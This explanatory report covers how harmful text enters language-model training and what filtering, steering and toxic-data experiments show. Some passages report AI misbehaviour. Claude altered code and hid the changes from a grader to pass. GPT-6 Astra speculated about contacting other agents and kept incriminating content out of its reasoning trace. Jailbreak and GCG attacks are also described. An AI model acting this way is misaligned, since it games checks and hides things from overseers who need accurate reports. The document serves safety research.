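# Training AI systems on harmful content and separating reasoning from action in language models

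## How harmful material gets into training and reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Much of that text comes from the web, so it includes hate speech and instructions for crimes. Developers can remove some of this harmful material before training, but people disagree about how much. Some argue that a model cannot recognise or refuse harmful content it has never seen in training, while others argue that models absorb what they are trained on and that it is safest if they never learn dangerous knowledge.

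Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain ideas no developer would accept in the answer. Developers need to work out what harmful material to expose a model to, and whether harmful reasoning can be kept separate from harmful action. Exposure here means any training in which the model reads or produces harmful text.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), often takes more computing power and data than any other stage. At each point in an enormous corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the corpus. This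 formula gives every token equal weight, whether it comes from a racist rant or an encyclopedia article on racism.

Post-training turns the resulting predictor into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as a question followed by a good reply. In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same prompt. The developer can use many such comparisons to train a preference model, which scores new replies.

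In reinforcement learning, also part of post-training, the model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from examples to imitate. The developer chooses the tasks and the grader that scores the attempts. The grader may be a preference model, or a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

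This last process produces reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Their output consists of a reasoning trace, which the model writes first, and an answer, which is either text for the user or an action taken through a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

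### Where harmful material enters

Most harmful material enters training data through web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as one source. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same range and also lists Common Crawl.

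*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) estimated how much web data is harmful, using Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It sorted pages by intent. "Toxic" pages promote harm or explain how to do it, while "topical" pages discuss harm, such as a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders. Toxic content made up 2.1–4.1% of the corpora and topical content 3.4–10.6%. At the lowest toxic rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain roughly 210 billion toxic tokens before any filtering. The labels behind these figures come from automated classifiers, because the datasets are too large to read by hand. The ratio between the two categories is perhaps more useful to a developer than either figure. Text about harm seems to be more common than text that promotes it, and crude filters confuse the two. For example, a keyword rule that catches "self-harm" will also remove articles on preventing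 suicide.

Developers also add harmful text to training data on purpose, to teach a model to decline. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. At each turn the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. Anthropic trained a preference model on these comparisons, treating the picked reply as the worse one, and then used the preference model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

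The assistant was never trained to imitate the harmful replies. It encountered harmful content in the requests and in its own low-scoring replies. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained on both kinds of comparison. This shows that the extra training worked, but not that exposure to harmful text was the cause, because the safer models had also lost reward for harmful replies. The team thought that picking the worse reply was a thorough way to explore bad behaviour but probably not an ideal way to teach good behaviour. Anthropic still uses crowd workers to choose between replies and carry out adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

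Reinforcement learning can add bad examples that no person wrote. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, reports that in some training exercises Claude altered code and hid the changes from the automated grader to get a passing mark. When a trick like this succeeds, it earns reward, and training makes it more likely to recur. Filtering the corpus cannot prevent this, because the model produces the text during training. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the records of these sessions and asked for a summary of the work, without asking about the hidden changes. The summaries mentioned them 96.2% of the time. This figure measures honesty afterwards and doesn't show how often the changes were hidden or how often hiding them earned reward.

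The model's own reasoning is another source of harmful material. Even if the grader reads only the answer, training makes the whole attempt more or less probable, including the reasoning trace. In OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises and searched the traces for speculation about other AI agents that might be present and open to contact, which was not part of the task. They found it in 43% of a sample of runs by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra the figure was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases, so it speculated about contact much more often than it attempted it. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there, so the drop from 43% may partly reflect speculation that Astra didn't write down.

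### Four kinds of harmful material

Whether a model should see a harmful text may depend on what kind of text it is.

Toxic speech, such as a forum post that insults immigrants, is the most familiar kind of harmful material. The harm comes from the post's wording and attitude, not from any secret information in it. A model that helps moderate the forum must distinguish such a post from a complaint about immigration policy, so the developer has a reason to let the model learn what abuse looks like.

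Dangerous technical knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous microbe, is different because the information itself may be what an attacker lacks. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while useful abilities held up. Such filtering is difficult because much of this knowledge is closely related to ordinary chemistry and medicine.

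Training data can also show compliance with harmful requests, such as a transcript in which an assistant cheerfully writes a scam email. The facts in it may be commonplace, but developers worry about the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way, as distinct from what it knows how to do. A model that predicts many such transcripts may learn that assistants comply with harmful requests.

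Depictions of AI systems misbehaving may be harmful as training data even when they contain nothing a person could use to hurt anyone. For example, a model trained on a short story in which a ship's computer lies to the crew to avoid being switched off might draw on that story when it has to act as an AI system itself. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reported in its January 2026 issue that discussion of AI in pretraining data increases misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended.

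A developer could sensibly treat these categories differently. Removing weapons chemistry risks losing some useful chemistry, while removing stories about rogue computers would probably reduce a model's technical skill only slightly. The categories overlap, though. For example, a transcript in which an AI assistant explains how to write a computer virus belongs to the last three.

### Refusals, jailbreaks, probes and steering

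Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on filtering experiments by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes refusal training as suppressing undesirable knowledge and cites the many known jailbreaks as a sign that this suppression is fragile. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it learned to refuse, for example by presenting a forbidden recipe as dialogue in a play.

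How easily safeguards can be bypassed changes over time. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past them around half of the time when given ten attempts. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long conversations. A model that resists jailbreaks better can still have the harmful knowledge. Developers can directly observe the gap between what a model knows and what it tends to do by testing a version without safeguards. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 for this purpose. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign without human help, and the finished model refused the tasks.

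Researchers can measure recognition, a model's ability to tell harmful material from harmless, by asking the model to classify examples and counting its errors, or by examining its internal activity with a probe. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a vector h, a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that computes w·h + b and converts the result into a probability that some concept, such as "this request is harmful", is present. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If it classifies the new ones correctly, the model's internal activity contains information about the concept. *AI Safety at the Frontier* highlighted a monitoring system that combines probes with larger classifiers and can make checks using far less computation and with fewer mistakes.

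A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Steering can provide stronger evidence. While the model writes, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction in the space of internal activity and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If v corresponds to a trait such as flattery, a positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it. The same digest describes an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity. Models drift along it in emotionally charged conversations, and harmful replies become more common as they do. This is a correlation, but steering a model along the axis and checking whether its replies change would test whether the drift is a cause.

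### What developers say about filtering

Filtering means removing selected documents or tokens from training data before the model learns from them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes in unusual detail how the company filtered violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator. OpenAI wrote a description of each category and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then trained classifiers, improved them with human labels for the hard cases, and ran them over hundreds of millions of images. It set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this produced many false alarms. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI accepted this because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget.

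The filter unintentionally skewed the data towards men. Captions with the word "woman" became 14% less frequent, while captions with "man" became only 6% less frequent. A test model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It corrected most of the imbalance by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of images the filter had made rarer. After this change, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" was 1% more frequent.

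Descriptions of safety practice now routinely include data filtering. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey from the governance research organisation GovAI, lists it as one of five current practices, along with post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes it among the methods that prevent a model from acquiring dangerous abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper which warns that alignment methods can also serve censors, explains that filtering is attractive because a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This exception matters for any assistant that can search the web, since search results can add the missing information to its prompt.

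Individual companies disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card mentions safety classifiers that help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports filtering "for quality and safety" and lists keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files as possible ways to exclude illegal material. Anthropic names "deduplication and classification" among its methods but doesn't specify which subjects its classifiers look for. The model card for an open-weight OpenAI model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), is more specific and describes filtering aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

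The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that large companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns, and that academic and non-profit groups can seldom afford to run the experiments themselves. In 2022 OpenAI published the share of data its filters removed and admitted that most of the removed data was harmless. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 describe filtering but don't give the share of data removed or how much of it was harmless.

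## The argument that a model must see harm to recognise it

Developers who filter their training data expect a model to be safer for never having read the removed text. Some researchers argue the opposite, at least for toxic speech. In their view, a model that has read plenty of abuse can tell it apart from ordinary talk, and a developer can then train the model not to be abusive. The argument has four premises:

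1. To avoid producing harmful text, a model must recognise it.
2. To recognise harmful text, a model needs an internal representation of harm, meaning a pattern in its activity that appears when text is harmful and is absent when it isn't.
3. A model forms this representation from examples in its training data.
4. Once the representation exists, post-training can use it to suppress harmful behaviour.

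If all four hold, removing harmful text from pretraining makes the finished model harder to control. Supporters accept that a model trained on a lot of abusive text will be more abusive straight after pretraining, but they rely on post-training to more than make up the difference.

### Wu's essay on filtering

Jeff Wu, whose job included fine-tuning language models, made an early version of this argument in a May 2021 essay, *Filtering vs finetuning*. Wu gave the example of a developer who wants an anti-racist model. If the developer removed racist documents from the corpus, a user could still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the model might be able to write it by generalising from other essays. Wu preferred to keep the racist documents, treat pretraining as "learning knowledge", and add a fine-tuning stage for "learning behavior" that would encourage the model to argue against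 the thesis. Wu compared this to raising a child, who needs to learn what racism is and how to combat it, but called the analogy very imperfect.

Wu acknowledged that fine-tuning is harder, because good examples are expensive and someone has to decide what the model should do in contested cases. Filtering lets a developer put off that decision, which Wu considered a disadvantage. Wu predicted that filtering will work less well as models improve, because a better model can infer the intent behind a racist essay even if it has seen nothing similar. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model needs fewer examples to learn the values a developer wants. Wu had no strong opinion on what developers should do at the time, but thought that pretraining data clearly needed improvement.

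The forecast is in tension with the premise that models learn to recognise harm from examples. If a capable model can work out racist intent without having read similar text, filtering won't stop it from writing the essay or from recognising it as racist. Wu gave a good reason to think that filtering is not enough to make a model safe, but the further claim that filtering makes a model harder to make safe needs experiments.

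### Early evidence from toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one aspect of the corpus at a time. To filter for toxicity they used the Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, which scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, the strictest. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, leaving a more toxic corpus.

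Longpre and colleagues measured how often each model continued a prompt with text Perspective rated as toxic. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled posts and tested how well it identified toxic ones. Models pretrained on heavily filtered data produced toxic text least often but were the worst at identifying it. Models pretrained on data from the inverse filter were the best at identifying it on every dataset. The researchers concluded that developers should prioritise identification during pretraining and rely on later methods to curb toxic output.

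Filtering also shrinks the corpus, which could explain some of the loss. At the strictest threshold, only 61% of the data remained, and average performance on question-answering tasks fell by 2.7%. But the inverse filter also removed about 8% of the data, and the resulting model was 1.7% better at question answering and better at identifying toxicity. Corpus size therefore can't be the whole explanation.

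Fine-tuning on labelled abuse did not close the gap in identification, so examples added after pretraining may not fully replace those left out of it. The gap may be modest, though. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues dropped whole sources from the corpus, and the resulting models still identified most abuse. Removing Common Crawl, which supplied 27% of the data and much of the toxic text, reduced identification by 1.9%. Removing books reduced identification by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%.

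Two months later, Meta gave similar reasons in *Llama 2* (2023) for not scrubbing toxic data from pretraining. It left the data in partly to help models detect hate speech and partly to avoid accidentally removing some demographic groups. Meta's classifier flagged about 0.2% of the English documents it checked as toxic. Meta also observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training, as the argument predicts. But Llama 2 did no better than other models on measures of toxicity, and Meta suspected its light filtering was the reason.

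### A toy model of crowded representations

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggested why exposure to harmful content might make a model easier to control. They started from the idea that a neural network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, so a network with more features than dimensions must let some directions overlap. Steering the model along one of these overlapping directions also moves it along others. For example, steering a model away from toxicity might damage its grasp of something unrelated.

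Li and colleagues measured the overlap with a quantity they called entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j.

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units along one moves it 8 units along the other. Opposite directions also interfere, because more of one feature means less of the other, so the definition uses the absolute value.

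When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, some entanglement is unavoidable. The most entangled feature must score at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

If a network represents 12 features in 4 dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least N²/M, which is 144/4 = 36. The 12 self-pairs contribute 1 each, which leaves at least 24 for the 12 × 11 = 132 pairs of different features, an average of at least about 0.18. The largest squared cosine can't be smaller than the average, so the largest cosine is at least the square root of that average, about 0.43. A network reaches this minimum only by spreading its directions as evenly as possible. If it gives one feature a direction well away from the rest, the others have to be closer together.

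In their toy experiment, Li and colleagues generated 12 distinct sequences from three simple random processes that shared four symbols, and treated each sequence as a feature. They trained a tiny language model with a four-dimensional internal state on the sequences ten times, each time from a different random starting point. They made one process rarer than the other two and varied how rare it was. When it was very rare, its features were much more entangled than the others. As the process's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards the other features' average of around 0.8.

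Li and colleagues suggested that toxicity in a filtered corpus resembles the rare process, so its direction overlaps with those of more common concepts. The comparison is weaker for wider models because, however many features there are, the minimum possible entanglement is at most 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. That limit is 0.5 for the toy model but only about 0.03 for a model with 1,024 dimensions, the size Li and colleagues trained next. A model that wide may still crowd its concepts together, but the geometry requires much less overlap.

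### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the larger test, Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4 and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

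The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it classified toxic statements. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained on the same total number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% when 4chan text made up 20% of the tokens. Guessing would score 25%, so models of this size can't show much about whether 4chan text reduces general knowledge.

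Li and colleagues then compared the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 25%. For each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, they fitted a probe to predict whether people had rated a statement as toxic. The statements came from Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless text about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. Average accuracy on new statements was higher in the 4chan model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, and the steering method acts only on the best heads. The team also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. About 11 were toxic words in the 4chan model, compared with about 6 in the model trained without 4chan text.

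The main experiment tested whether the better representation made toxicity easier to suppress. The team steered the 30 best heads at three strengths and compared the results with those from a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate preference model. They used 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of unfinished sentences designed to draw out abuse. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. To check whether the methods had damaged the model, the team also recorded its loss on ordinary web text, which is the average of −log p for the next token. Lower is better for every figure in the table.

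| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
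| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but any of the treatments made it less toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it scored 16.25 on Toxigen, compared with 36.30 for the clean model, and the two models' losses were almost equal. Its score was also lower than the 22.02 and 18.99 reached by two methods that label pretraining text with its toxicity.

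Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity score, 2.63, but made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it went from being about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones to choosing among about 25. Some of the fall in toxicity may reflect less coherent writing.

Comparing the models at similar levels of damage is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both gave losses just under 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model was still far ahead on Toxigen, at 8.19 against 19.82, but its advantage disappeared on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.28 against 13.33. This is possibly because the probes were trained on Toxigen statements, so the steering may suit Toxigen prompts best. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of examples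 greatly affects how well steering works. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter model towards or away from refusing, a combined score for the share of prompts they could flip ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the dataset used to find the steering direction. They also cite earlier findings that a steering direction can work on some inputs and have the reverse effect on others.

The DPO result may be the most relevant to developers, because they already use preference training to make assistants. On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO barely changed the clean model's score but cut the 4chan model's from 46.08 to 13.02, with hardly any increase in loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model did only slightly better than the clean one.

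The steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. Their toxicity rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% and had risen again by 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment and do not recommend one as high as 25%.

They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that uses a model's internals to search for prompts that produce harmful completions. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model, so exposure gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. This difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance, and the 4chan model was also more damaged.

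### Avoiding harm without recognising it

The first premise, that a model must recognise harmful text to avoid producing it, seems too strong for everyday output. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text but still wrote less of it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. Removing the toxic or hateful sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of all its sentences, significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly hurt its performance. As a control, removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much.

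Other methods reduce toxicity without discarding whole documents. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the tokens that contribute most to toxic behaviour and suppresses their effect during training. This made models up to 10 times less toxic than untreated ones and up to 3 times less toxic than alternatives such as DPO did. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes cleaning the raw text before training, which substantially lowered toxicity with a negligible effect on later tasks.

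A model that rarely writes insults may still be a poor moderator, and it may not notice when a user politely asks for help with a racist pamphlet. The premise is much more convincing when the harm comes from the user. Cleaning the corpus could make such harm somewhat harder to recognise. *Detoxification for LLM* warns that strict cleaning can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity, which a moderator often needs to detect.

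Recognising harm is also not enough to make a model refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that a model may still represent something as harmful while complying with the request.

### Specimens and descriptions

The word "examples" in the third premise could mean specimens of abuse, such as a racist forum post, or descriptions of it, such as an encyclopedia article on racist propaganda or a moderator's handbook. Li and colleagues showed that adding many specimens helps, but not that descriptions would fail to have the same effect.

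To find out, researchers could train one model on abusive posts, a second on an equal amount of text about abuse, and a third on an equal amount of polite forum chat. The polite chat is needed because, besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan posts are full of slang and argument, and some of the benefit may come from that variety. Li and colleagues raise this possibility when they explain the small gain in general knowledge. They also trained their 4chan models on more text overall, and repeated only the MMLU test with equal amounts. The extra text did not improve the models' loss on ordinary web pages, though, so it probably did not make them better in general.

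The clean model had read no 4chan posts, yet its probes were only about one percentage point less accurate on average. It had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary web text, which includes discussion of abuse and some abuse that filters missed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that a broad concept of harm forms easily. In the open model OLMo-3, a direction for an "Evil" character, one that harms and manipulates people, formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from very early in training could still steer the finished model. Cruelty is common in fiction and news, so this doesn't show how much text a model needs to learn a coded insult that only members of one forum use.

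No one seems to have directly replicated the Olmo-1B experiment from 2026. The nearest test, which concerns knowledge instead of speech, had a different result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, discuss Wu's argument and find that models can learn to refuse medical questions even after filtering has removed medical text. They argue that toxicity differs because a model without medical training only has to detect that a question is unfamiliar, while abuse consists largely of familiar words and the model has to detect how the writer uses them. If they are right, the argument from exposure is strongest for toxic speech, where Longpre and Li tested it.

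### How much exposure a large model needs

Li and colleagues got their best steering results with 10% 4chan text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* estimates that 2.1–4.1% of unfiltered web data is toxic, so a developer would have to add toxic text to reach 10%. Most developers are instead deciding whether to remove the few percent already there, and the experiment has no runs between 0 and 5%. The closest runs, at 5%, lowered the score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 29.67 to 19.85 with DPO, so a smaller share of toxic text may bring a good part of the benefit.

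How heavily developers can filter also depends on whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain amount. The 10% runs contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with 2.1% toxic text, a filter that caught 99% of the toxic tokens would still leave about 2 billion. Developers of large models can therefore filter heavily and lose little ability to recognise toxicity if the amount matters. If the share matters, though, the same filter could leave toxicity as poorly represented as the rare process in the toy model. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because all the models had one billion parameters and were trained on similar amounts of text.

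### Whose words a toxicity filter removes

Filters also make mistakes, and these affect some people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and then ran seven common filters on samples of Common Crawl. They identified the people named in each page, looked up their gender and origin in the public database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

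The C4 word list, made up largely of sexual terms, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. A classifier from another open corpus removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the occupation that filters removed most often among Western women. Not all filters produce this gap. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in every group. Longpre and colleagues used thresholds as low as 0.3, where the gap might be larger.

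*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), looked at sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. That figure overstates the error rate on ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety classifier marked as toxic or demeaning.

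Neither study trained a model on the filtered text, so neither shows how filtering affects a model's ability to recognise harm. But they complicate the evidence from Longpre and colleagues. If a filter removes a transgender writer's account of harassment along with the harassment itself, the model loses a description of abuse as well as an example of it, and either loss could explain why it recognises abuse less well. A developer might respond by building a filter that distinguishes discussion from abuse instead of giving up on filtering.

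### When post-training is missing or undone

The last premise, that post-training can suppress the behaviour, has the most direct experimental support but is also the riskiest to rely on. Before any steering or preference training, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 46.08 on Real Toxicity Prompts, about 50% higher than the clean model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep those measures in place, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can leave out the steering or train the model further.

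Li and colleagues began from earlier evidence that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output instead of erasing it. They reasoned that because the knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer may as well strengthen it so that the model can better tell when its own output is toxic. The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites similar evidence and points out that later fine-tuning, even with harmless intentions, may bring suppressed behaviour back. Fine-tuning has less to bring back in a model that never had a strong tendency towards abuse.

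Exposure to harmful examples in pretraining may also affect how far bad behaviour learned later spreads. In experiments with artificial data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% and then fine-tuned the models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. As the share increased, the rate at which bad behaviour spread to other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. The shares of misaligned examples were far higher than in any real corpus, so the result is more a reason for caution than an estimate of the risk.

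A developer who accepts the argument for insults has little reason to extend it to all harmful material. A model may need to read some insults to understand them, but a weapons protocol is dangerous because of the information it contains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that no developer benefits from having such content in its training data.

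## Refusing dangerous knowledge the model never learned

A developer who leaves weapons research out of the training data hopes the model will be unable to explain it, however cleverly a user asks. People will still ask, and the developer wants the model to decline clearly instead of inventing an answer. If models can recognise only the kinds of harm they have read about, a filtered model should be bad at declining these questions. Researchers have tested how much knowledge a model loses when its training data is filtered, and whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows.

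### Knowledge and propensity

A model's knowledge, meaning what it could tell a user who got past all its safeguards, doesn't always match its willingness to help. One model may know how to break into a computer but decline to help, while another may agree but write code that doesn't work.

In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI used this distinction to explain a conflict in the evidence. Its own filtered models stayed largely ignorant of dangerous biology even under attack, while experiments on toxic text had suggested that filtering can make a model harder to control. EleutherAI also attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered versions were not consistently better than the unfiltered ones at resisting harmful fine-tuning, and prompts containing a series of bad examples still worked on them.

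EleutherAI hypothesizes that exposure to harmful content helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to attempt harmful requests. A model can be rude without having any precise information. Scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small part of the training documents, so a developer can keep a model from learning them by removing those documents.

EleutherAI offers this as speculation and leaves open the question of refusal. Willingness to help with a harmful request is a propensity, even when the request is technical. Removing the facts makes the model less able to help but no less willing, and exposure to them might still matter for teaching it to refuse. Some skills also fall between the two categories. Hacking, for example, depends both on facts about particular software flaws and on general programming ability, which few developers would want to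 remove.

### How much knowledge filtering removes

EleutherAI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. It wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological threats, and it tested for that knowledge with fairly harmless questions that experts had written to stand in for dangerous ones.

The filter had two stages. EleutherAI used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went on to a second check, and the others, more than 90% of the total, were kept. A small classifier then checked the remaining documents and removed only those it classified as dangerous, so an article that mentioned pathogens in passing could stay. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

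The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter used the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

A model can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the subject. In the original test, always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. EleutherAI therefore removed the easily guessed questions and ran another version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop.

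Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment, by Chen and colleagues. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance shrank by 33%. The model trained on unfiltered data already scored close to chance, so the test had little room to show an effect.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Of the six ways they tried to spot harmful documents, the best on their test set was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules. But when they used it as a second check after a small fine-tuned classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filtering at all. The small classifier worked better alone. The team suspected that the test documents, which were synthetic, differed too much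 from real web pages.

### Attacks on a filtered model

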